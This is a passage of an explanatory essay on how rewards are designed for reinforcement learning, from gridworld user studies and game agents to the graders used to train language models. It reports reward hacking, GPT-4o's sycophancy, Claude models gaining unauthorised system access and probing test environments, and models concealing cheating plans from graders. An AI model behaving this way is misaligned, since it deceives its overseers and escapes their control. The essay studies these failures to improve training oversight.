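Booth and colleagues trace most of the invalid rewards to a single mistake. Participants judged how good each state was by itself, but training increases the sum of rewards over time. In the recordings, 83% of participants reasoned about states one at a time, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. One participant said that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. This is the reward function that participant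 wrote, beside the task metric and the best one from Singh and colleagues' original search:

| State | Participant's reward | Task metric | Best in the original search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The best policy under the participant's reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of states sounds reasonable. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance in the smaller grid. An agent that keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step. If it goes for food instead and is lucky enough not to get thirsty again for 15 steps, it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way there, 6 × 1 = 6 while it eats, and 9 × (−1) = −9 on the way back. The total is −0.3 over 24 steps, whereas drinking for 24 steps earns 7.2. On the task metric,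 the trip scores 6 and drinking scores 0. The trip earns more than drinking under the participant's reward only if the agent goes at least 26 steps without getting thirsty, which has a probability of about 6%.

Lowering all four numbers by 0.3, so that drinking earns nothing, would not help, because every episode lasts 200 steps and every policy would lose the same 60 points. The differences in reward between states are what matter. For a hungry agent, becoming thirsty lowers the reward by 1.3 per step under this function, while eating when not thirsty raises it by only 0.7. In the reward function from the original search, the corresponding differences are 0.04 and 0.51.

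Another participant knew about this problem, remarking that if the agent got a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, it would collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. The participant still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state, and the function failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

The researchers' other headline figure, that 68% of participants overfit their rewards, is weaker. It refers to 15 of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout. The researchers retrained all of these participants' reward functions with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as overfitting if, with any one of these algorithms, a rejected reward function beat the submitted one by 20,000 steps without hunger, out of a million. Some gaps were far larger. One participant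 rejected a reward function that scored about 138,000 with DDQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

However, the test does not use the algorithm and settings that the participant chose. It shows that a rejected reward would have done better in a different setup. The formal definition of overfitting also requires that the submitted reward did better in the participant's own setup, which the test does not check, so some of the 15 may simply have picked a worse reward. When the researchers instead averaged the results over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) counted as overfitting.

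### Scoring a reward without training

If people find it hard to foresee what a reward function will lead to, it could help to score the function without a training run. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Someone who knows the task ranks a set of episodes from best to worst, and the coefficient is Kendall's tau between that ranking and a ranking of the same episodes by their returns under the reward function.

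In one example, a car earns 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so Kendall's rank correlation coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

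Muslimani and colleagues tried the coefficient with 11 practitioners, again in Hungry-Thirsty. The participants saw pairs of reward functions, based on ones that Booth's participants had written, and chose the one in each pair that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 episodes. Each participant did this with the reward functions alone, with their coefficients, and with the coefficients and a plot of where the rankings differed.

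When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. More than half did no better than chance, though three chose correctly every time. Accuracy rose to 93% with the coefficient and 95% with both the coefficient and the plot. The average workload they reported, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 with the reward functions alone to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with both.

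The "expert" in this study was the task metric, which the researchers used both to rank the 12 episodes and to decide which reward function trained better agents. Participants who were shown the coefficient therefore nearly had the answer. The 65% is more informative because it shows how hard it is for practitioners to predict training results from four numbers.

A later experiment removed some of these shortcuts. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the reward themselves for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight terms, and the participants chose the weights. One of the researchers acted as the expert and picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. They could all see the return their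 current weights gave each clip, and six could also see the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

The researchers then trained agents on the final reward functions. On average, the agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient and in 20% if not. The second group had only five people, and its standard error was also 20 percentage points. If that error was calculated across the five participants, one reward function must have succeeded nearly every time and the other four almost never, so one more successful reward function would have doubled the group's average.

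Participants changed the weights 44 times on average if they saw the coefficient and 50 times if they didn't. No agent was trained between changes, because that would have made the sessions impractically long. The study shows how people revise a reward against fixed examples, which is quicker than ordinary trial and error but can't reveal a loophole that only a trained agent would find.

### Small samples and simple worlds

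The percentages from these studies are rough. If the participants had been random samples of practitioners, 16 failures among the 30 who designed rewards would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 34% to 72%, and the survey's 22 out of 24 with a true rate of about 73% to 99%. But both groups were volunteers from a few institutions. The studies also aren't fully independent, since each shares at least one author with another and two of them use the same gridworld.

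In Hungry-Thirsty, researchers can compute the best policy and say for certain that a reward function is wrong, which is rarely possible for a robot on a real road. The results are therefore good evidence that trained people can get even a small reward function wrong, and they show the reasoning behind the mistakes. They are poor evidence of how often working designers end up with a bad reward, since those designers may have weeks instead of an hour and many start from a reward function that has worked for someone else. However, working designers often lack the clear task metric that the gridworld provides. The driving audit suggests that extra time doesn't remove the errors, because the reward functions it examined had been published.

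A limited search found no comparable survey or observation of people who train language models. They often get rewards from reward models and graders instead of setting a few numbers by hand, so the figures for gridworlds and driving may not apply to them.

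## Rewards in published game and robot systems

The teams that built well-known game-playing systems had far more time and computing power than the volunteers who designed rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. These teams' papers usually state the reward and sometimes explain where it came from. Some teams used the game's built-in reward unchanged, while others wrote their own and kept revising it.

### Rewards that came with the game

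AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world champion at Go in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017) learned from the results of games. The rules determine who has won, so nobody had to decide how much a captured stone or a well-protected king was worth. The result of a game is the clearest case of a reward that designers fix once, and it carries over easily from one game to another. AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) with a single architecture, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games.

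A reward for winning gave the Pac-Man beginner nothing to learn from, but AlphaZero could learn from one because it played against itself. A beginner that plays Go at random still wins about half its games against an equally bad opponent, so it gets useful rewards from the start. The games are also fairly short, usually 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019).

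Atari games come with a score that could serve as the reward, but high scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used one algorithm with the same settings to learn seven games, so during training it replaced every increase in the score with 1 and every decrease with −1, a step known as reward clipping. This kept the learning updates to a similar size in every game, but the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

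In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet earns 25 points and a ghost at least 100, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). Suppose the agent has time to eat either one ghost or two pellets. The ghost adds at least 100 points to the score and the pellets add 50, but clipping reduces each reward to 1, so the ghost is worth 1 and the two pellets are worth 2. An agent that maximises the clipped reward will eat the pellets.

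The makers of each game chose which events earned points, and the researchers' only change was to clip the rewards in every game to suit the learning algorithm. But they judged the agents by the original score, so the reward differed from the task metric. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still trains on clipped rewards and reports the unclipped scores.

### The boat that never finished the race

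A game's own score can be a poor measure of what the designers want even without clipping. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, though most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The researchers assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark.

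The agent found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players. Its score was also higher than was possible by completing the course normally. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases like this, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want.

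DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. The boat gains points whenever it hits a target and loses none when it circles back, so the rewards do not cancel as they would under a potential-based bonus. A plot of the score would have looked like a success, so someone had to watch the boat to see the problem. Clark and Amodei suggest remedies such as learning from human demonstrations or feedback, but do not report a corrected reward for the game.

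### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character. OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions in April 2019, chose about 20,000 actions for each character in a typical 45-minute game. Its designers wanted to maximise the probability of beating professional players, but rewarding only wins would have made it hard to work out which of those actions had mattered.

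They therefore wrote a reward function with 21 weighted terms, including these:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | One hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
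| Spending a second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | One hero |

Some of these numbers are misleading on their own. The −0.6 for a kill only reduces the large reward a hero already earns from the gold and experience that a kill brings. The designers also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. The listed reward for destroying a barracks is higher than the one for winning, but after 45 minutes a barracks earns only about 0.6, while a win still earns 5. Finally, the designers subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that one side's gain was the other side's loss.

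Another setting, called team spirit, controlled how much the heroes shared. If a hero's own reward is ρ, the team's average is ρ̄ and team spirit is τ, then the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero collects 100 gold, worth a reward of 0.6, while the other four earn nothing. The average reward is 0.12. If τ is 0.3, the first hero receives 0.456 and each of the others receives 0.036. If τ is 1, all five receive 0.12.

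Berner and colleagues write that they "constructed the reward function once at the start of the project", using team members' knowledge of the game. They made minor tweaks when new versions of the game came out, and their original choice of what to reward worked fairly well. Taken alone, this would place OpenAI Five close to AlphaZero, whose reward was also fixed by people at the start.

Their appendices describe further revisions. The designers noticed that the heroes tended to stay together in one part of the map, so they assigned heroes to areas and added the penalty for leaving those areas. A later test suggested this may not have been necessary. They also raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 during training, and lengthened the time horizon, which sets the discount factor, from 60 to 840 seconds. They briefly drew team spirit at random in each game, then decided this wasn't helping.

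The revisions to team spirit have a plausible justification. In short experiments, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the start of training, but 0.5 soon did better. Selfish rewards give an agent clearer feedback on its own actions early in training, while shared rewards are closer to what the designers wanted. As with the optimal rewards of Singh and colleagues, the best reward depended on the learner's abilities, which here changed during training.

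These changes happened during a single training run that lasted ten months. Starting again after every change would have been too expensive, so the team developed ways to transfer the trained network to a modified system. People were therefore revising the reward during the inner loop, before the policy was finished. The team then trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch. It reached the same level of skill in about two months, using roughly a fifth of the computing power. Most of its settings stayed fixed, but team spirit and the time horizon still changed on a simplified schedule based on the first run.

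It is unclear how much of this reward design was necessary. In a small-scale test, the team trained an agent on wins and losses alone. It learned much more slowly than an agent with the full reward, but it reached 155 on the team's rating scale. On that scale, random play scores 0, a simple scripted opponent about 100, and the version that beat the champions 254. The test doesn't show whether the agent could have reached 254 with enough training.

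The detailed reward may also have kept training from finding some improvements. While investigating a bug, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it play better, winning about 55% of games against the unmodified version. The team believes training had not found this improvement because the detailed reward stayed about the same.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

Gran Turismo Sophy, which Sony AI developed to race simulated cars in a PlayStation game, had to be fast without driving unfairly. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, call its reward a "hand-tuned linear combination" of eight terms:

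| Term | How the designers calculated it |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the track's centre line, except while off the course |
| Off-course penalty | Time off the course multiplied by the speed or its square, depending on the track |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Tyre-slip penalty | How far the tyres slide in a direction other than the one they point in |
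| Passing bonus | Metres gained on nearby opponents, minus metres lost |
| Any-collision penalty | A fixed amount for touching another car, whoever is at fault |
| Rear-end penalty | The square of the speed difference when hitting a car in front |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | A further fixed amount for collisions that were probably unacceptable |

The designers used the last term only on Sarthe, the fastest of three tracks, where they left out the tyre-slip penalty. They set the weights separately for each track.

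The designers also tried a simpler reward, a constant penalty for each time step. According to their first draft, quoted in a referee's comment in Nature's *Peer Review File*, an agent trained this way did not learn to complete the track. With a reward for progress, the agent learned to do so in a few hours.

Most of the other terms address a particular kind of bad driving. With the progress reward alone, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent, since it could collect plenty of reward without risking a collision. The passing bonus gave it a reason to overtake. The agent loses whatever it gained from this bonus if the opponent catches up, a rule meant to stop it from profiting by repeating a cycle, as the CoastRunners boat did. When the designers removed the off-course penalty in a test on one track, the share of laps that stayed within the boundaries fell from 98% to 90%, and the average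 lap became slower. Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* explains that the tyre-slip penalty is meant to speed up learning, and that the other time-trial terms should be enough without it.

Fair driving was harder to express because human stewards judge collisions in context and the rules are ambiguous. The team tried several penalties that depended on who was to blame, but stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. The team then penalised every collision, regardless of fault. On Sarthe, increasing this penalty made the agent timid, so they added the penalty for unsporting collisions instead. The team designed the reward by trial and error, and used test drivers' opinions as part of the measure of success.

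Sophy lost a team event to four leading human players in July 2021 by 86 points to 70, and won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. Between the two events, its developers made small changes to the reward, enlarged the network, and improved the training scenarios and practice opponents. The scores therefore can't show how much the reward changes helped.

The designers also selected among trained policies. They saved thousands of them, narrowed them down with automated tests, and had a committee review the results and videos before test drivers raced against the remaining policies. A referee objected that human expertise had gone into nearly every part of the system, including the "rather multi-faceted reward function". The team replied that human judgement was necessary because nobody had a precise definition of sportsmanship.

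### What the papers leave out

People revised the rewards for both OpenAI Five and Sophy, although OpenAI Five's initial design held up fairly well. None of the systems above used a program to search for the reward, but other game-playing systems have, including agents that evolved their own rewards for a capture-the-flag game. Language models have also written rewards for Gran Turismo, and GTPlanet's *ChatGPT Could Teach the Next Gran Turismo Sophy How to Race* (2026) reports that three of the ten resulting agents outperformed the hand-tuned Sophy.

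It is harder to tell how many rewards each team tried, a problem that also arose in the driving audit. Berner and colleagues list changes made on 15 dates after training began, but leave out minor ones, such as improvements to the reward weights, and major ones that they later reversed. Wurman and colleagues tried "many variations" of the reward to get an acceptable start at Sarthe, but publish only the final weights.

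Published papers make reward design look more direct than it was. They include the version that worked and, at best, a few earlier ones that help explain it. Because a paper may leave out other revisions, nobody can use the ones it mentions to calculate the number of revisions per completed run. Projects that never found a good reward are also less likely to produce a paper. CoastRunners is an exception, but OpenAI published that failure because it was so striking, so it is weak evidence of how often a convenient score fails as a reward.

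All of these systems also learned in games, where a computer can measure each term of the reward exactly. Sophy's designers could read tyre slip and collisions directly from the game. In their reply to the referees, they acknowledge that real-world sensors are noisy, so a robot trained with the same reward terms might be rewarded for something that had not happened.

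## How companies set rewards for language models

Summarising a contract doesn't produce a score the way playing a video game does, so companies that train language models have to build whatever computes the reward, and it has to work for a huge variety of requests. In the terms used so far, the prompt is the starting state and the model is the policy. Each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one, and the episode ends when the response is complete. In the simplest arrangement, the model receives a single reward at the end for the whole response.

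Before reinforcement learning, developers train the model to predict text and then, usually, to imitate good responses, so it often earns some reward from the outset. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's rewards have to take into account: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. No single measure covers all of these, so developers use reward models, checks with a definite result, and models that judge responses against written criteria, often adding several of the resulting scores together.

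### Reward models

To build a reward model, a developer has a language model write two responses to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. After collecting many such comparisons, the developer trains a second model to give each response a number r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the response. The usual method relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as

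P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training then minimises the average, over all comparisons, of the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where y₊ is the response the rater preferred and y₋ is the other one. Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. It is then predicting a 73% chance that a rater will prefer A. If the rater does, the loss is 0.31. If the rater prefers B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores further in B's favour.

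The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. The gap between two scores reflects how consistently raters prefer one response, not how much better that response is. If 73% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, and if 90% do, it is about 2.2. A trivial improvement that nearly all raters notice can therefore raise the score more than an important one that many miss.

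Once trained, the reward model can score new responses without a rater. The original comparisons can also come from an AI model, as *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. In both cases, the developer chooses the prompts, the raters and their instructions, and an algorithm fits the reward model to the comparisons, so nobody writes the reward function line by line. The reward model is most reliable for responses like the ones raters compared, but the policy can get a higher reward by producing responses that the reward model overrates. For example, if the reward model scores long answers too highly, the policy will tend to write long answers.

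### Verifiable rewards

For some tasks, an ordinary program can check the model's output. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. Researchers call a reward based on such a check a verifiable reward or a rule-based reward. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of ways to learn from rewards, treats the two terms as equivalent.

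The simplest reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* points out that this sparse feedback makes learning noisy, and lists two alternatives. A developer can give credit for each correct step, or can reward an answer for agreeing with the model's other attempts at the same problem. The second option doesn't need a known solution, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will earn a high reward for it.

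A verifiable reward still involves design choices. Someone has to decide whether "0.5" counts when the stored answer is "1/2", and which cases the unit tests should cover. *Sailing by the Stars* cites a 2025 finding that random or incorrect rewards can substitute for correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. A rise in test scores after training therefore isn't enough to show that the reward was well designed.

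### Judging models with a written rubric

Many tasks have no definite answer to check. Even in programming, many solutions may pass the unit tests although some are better engineered than others, according to one researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain, who spoke to people in the industry for a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI. For such tasks, a developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and have a language model score answers against it.

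If the task is to summarise a lease for a tenant, a rubric might give 4 points for stating the notice period, 3 for stating the deposit and 3 for adding nothing that isn't in the lease. The judging model receives the lease, the summary and the rubric, and returns the points for each item in the rubric. A summary that gets the notice period and deposit right but makes up a rule about pets scores 7 out of 10, for a reward of 0.7.

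A developer can fix a rubric by editing a sentence, whereas changing a reward model takes new comparisons and more training. The rubric is also easy to read, so a colleague can spot a missing criterion. But it is a weighted sum of terms, like the rewards for self-driving cars, and can go wrong in the same ways. If a response loses only 3 points for adding a rule about pets, the model may learn to add one anyway because another criterion rewards thoroughness. The judge can also make mistakes, and training will reinforce responses that exploit them.

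### From scores to an update

The grader is the test, program or judging model that scores an attempt. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and the grader passes two. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, subtracts this mean from each reward to get the attempt's advantage, which is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The standard version then divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, about 0.43, which gives roughly +1.73 and −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantages.

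If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Subtracting the mean also cancels any part of the reward that all the attempts share. If the developer adds a bonus of 1 for correct formatting and all eight attempts earn it, the advantages stay at +0.75 and −0.25.

Even a perfectly accurate grader can be useless if the problem is too hard or too easy for the model. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row about 85% of the time. The chance of failing every attempt drops to about 27% with 64 attempts and 8% with 128. As the model improves, the developer has to replace problems it always solves with harder ones, even if the grading rule stays the same.

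### Who builds the tasks and graders

Barber and Denain spoke with nine people and received written answers from nine more, all from AI developers or companies that build training tasks. They describe a task as a prompt and a grader, run inside an environment that determines what actions the model can take and what those actions do. In one kind of task, the model has to fix a bug in a code repository, and the grader runs the tests. In another, the model works in an imitation of Excel, and the grader compares its spreadsheet with a reference solution.

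Specialist start-ups build many of these environments. Data vendors such as Mercor and Surge, which used to supply mainly human-labelled data, now sell them too and can quickly find people for a large project. AI developers also have in-house teams, which save them the vendor's margin and keep their training priorities secret. Software companies such as Salesforce and Slack know their own products best, and some have formed partnerships with AI developers. Barber and Denain don't know the details, but they think these partners often help build tasks or environments.

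The interviews and some published reports give an idea of the prices:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Especially complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a vendor | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. Mechanize, one of the start-ups, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing power per task, so a faulty $500 task could waste several times its price.

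Interviewees also gave targets for difficulty. Several wanted a model to solve a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, which fits the arithmetic above. One suggested including some tasks that the model can't yet solve, since they may become learnable later in training, and dropping a task when the pass rate reaches about 70%. A task with no successes may be impossible, so one founder wanted a second person to solve it without seeing the answer.

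Reward hacking was the interviewees' most consistent concern. A model that has to fix a bug may search online for the solution, or look through later versions of the code that already contain the fix, and so pass the tests without doing the work. Designers have to find and close these shortcuts, and the first attempt rarely succeeds. "It takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking," one founder said. The people who write the tasks are often experts in the subject rather than in machine learning, and interviewees found managing them and checking their work harder than recruiting them. One interviewee worried about contractors who use language models to do the job.

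Because the interviews are anonymous, readers can't check the claims or tell which companies they describe. Many of the interviewees sell environments, so they have a reason to stress how hard and valuable the work is. The interviewers chose the eighteen people, so they aren't a random sample of the industry, and nobody said how many iterations "many many iterations" meant. The price range is somewhat better supported, because several people agreed on it. Vendors are least reliable on what happens after the sale. One founder said it would be hard to tell how much customers use the environments for reinforcement learning and how much to collect good examples for a model to imitate.

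This affects the outer loop, because a vendor who never sees the trained model can't revise a grader based on what the model learned from it. Either the customer must revise the grader or it must send the results back to the vendor.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the mixed languages

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear account of its rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from two rule-based rewards, added together with equal weights. The accuracy reward checked whether the answer was correct. For maths, the model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a program could find it. The format reward checked the response's layout, including the markers around the model's reasoning. Neither reward gave credit for longer reasoning, but responses grew longer during training as the model learned to spend more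 time on problems.

DeepSeek chose not to use reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored the final answer or the individual steps. It said it had found these models susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek therefore based its choice of reward on how trained models behaved, but it reported this observation in one sentence, without saying how often the hacking occurred.

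DeepSeek's R1-Zero reasoned well, but its responses were hard to read and mixed languages. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover DeepSeek's models, the developers responded by training the full R1 on examples first, then running reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and language consistency. The accuracy reward could not have fixed the language mixing, because it depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Someone had to read the responses, decide that mixing languages was a fault, and write a reward for consistency.

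In a final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used reward models to improve helpfulness and safety across all kinds of tasks, but kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning. The survey argues that this was feasible only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. Another, simpler explanation is that helpfulness has no answer key that a program could check against, so DeepSeek accepted a reward that the model could hack only where it had no good alternative.

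### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI combined more signals to train an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the combination made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably increased the sycophancy further because it sometimes favours agreeable responses.

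An invented example shows how reward signals that are harmless alone can together favor flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and a new signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the new signal gets 30% of the weight, the frank answer still scores higher overall, by 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.13. If a second signal with the same bias also gets 30%, leaving 40% for the primary signal, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.14. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its reward signals, and only one of the changes it names was a new reward signal, so the real mechanism was more complicated.

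OpenAI's checks before the launch did not prevent the sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to launch the update despite their impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

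The A/B tests were a poor check on this reward because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just become a reward. A model trained to please users in the moment should do well on a test that measures the same thing. The testers' impressions, which were independent of the reward, were right.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI still had to decide what to reward. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it was changing how it collected feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. It also added sycophancy to its launch evaluations and promised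 to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the metrics look good.

### Faulty environments at Anthropic

By 2026, developers were training on so many tasks that the faulty ones had become hard to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company dealt with this over several months.

In February, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. The prompts in some environments mentioned a reviewer, and the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that had none. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. The OpenAI Five team, by contrast, kept its trained network whenever it revised the reward.

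In the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, required rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification, and asked the employees responsible for each environment to test and repair it. During the pause, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, and reinstated them only after repairs.

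After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic paused training in its higher-risk environments for several weeks in the summer. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect models that probe or try to escape their test environment. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or a better classifier.

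Anthropic admits that its review process missed some faults in training environments. Automated monitors had correctly flagged some environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the model kept training in those environments. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic writes that reward hacking becomes harder to monitor and reduce as models advance. It also suspects that the remaining faults contributed to the incidents, based partly on an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model on hackable environments.

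These are the company's statements about its own work, published after an embarrassing failure, and it has an interest in showing that it took the problem seriously. But the admissions about dismissed warnings and accidental training on the chain of thought are more credible because they don't flatter it. The 10% figure is harder to interpret because it includes only the faults that Anthropic found, and a stricter or more careful review might have found more.

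### What a grader should not see

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers use both AI agents and people to review the training data, and adjust graders to penalise models that try to exploit their environments. It also recommends that automated graders not have access to the model's chain of thought.

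A model's chain of thought often shows whether it cheated, and keeping this reasoning out of the reward helps preserve it as a check on the reward. Suppose a grader takes off points whenever a model writes that it plans to copy the answer. The model can avoid the penalty by not copying, or by copying without writing down the plan. If it learns to do the second, its developers lose the evidence they would have used to discover the fault. Anthropic follows the same principle, and modified its new classifier so that training would not encourage models to evade it.

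According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI's guidelines also recommend that several senior managers review the safety documentation for a training run, and that each be able to veto the run. They also recommend that developers be able to trace every use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including its use as a grader, so that they can undo the effects. This precaution matters more as models do more of the grading, because a faulty grader can pass its faults on to every model it helps to train.

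The report says OpenAI had begun putting these recommendations into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Readers can't check how OpenAI's graders work from either document. A stated policy is also weak evidence of what happens in every run, because Anthropic tried to avoid training on the chain of thought and found that it had trained on it by accident.

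In tests, released models differ widely in how often they engage in reward hacking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found reward hacking in 0.8% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Claude models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Better graders or other training may explain part of the gap, and the ranking might change with different test scenarios.

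### How far this is an outer loop

People at these companies revise rewards in response to what trained models do. DeepSeek added a reward after reading its model's output, OpenAI withdrew a model whose reward had gone wrong, and Anthropic changed environments during a run. The companies use programs to help flag faults, fit reward models and apply rubrics, but at Anthropic a person had to judge each flagged environment.

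Some revisions of rewards are not part of the outer loop, however. A task designer can measure a pass rate or look for a loophole by having an existing model attempt the task, without any training. Many of the repairs that Barber and Denain's interviewees describe may be of this kind. Like the revisions in the Lunar Lander study, these repairs can miss loopholes that appear only with training.

How often companies revise a reward depends on what counts as the reward. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new training. It tested many smaller adjustments separately before combining them, so there may be several trial versions for every released one. Changes to single tasks are far more frequent, but each affects only a tiny part of the total reward. The rule that gives 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem may never change,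 while the selection of problems changes throughout training. As with the game-playing systems, no developer has published a full record of its revisions, and the cases companies describe in detail are mostly failures that had already become public or successes they wanted to share.

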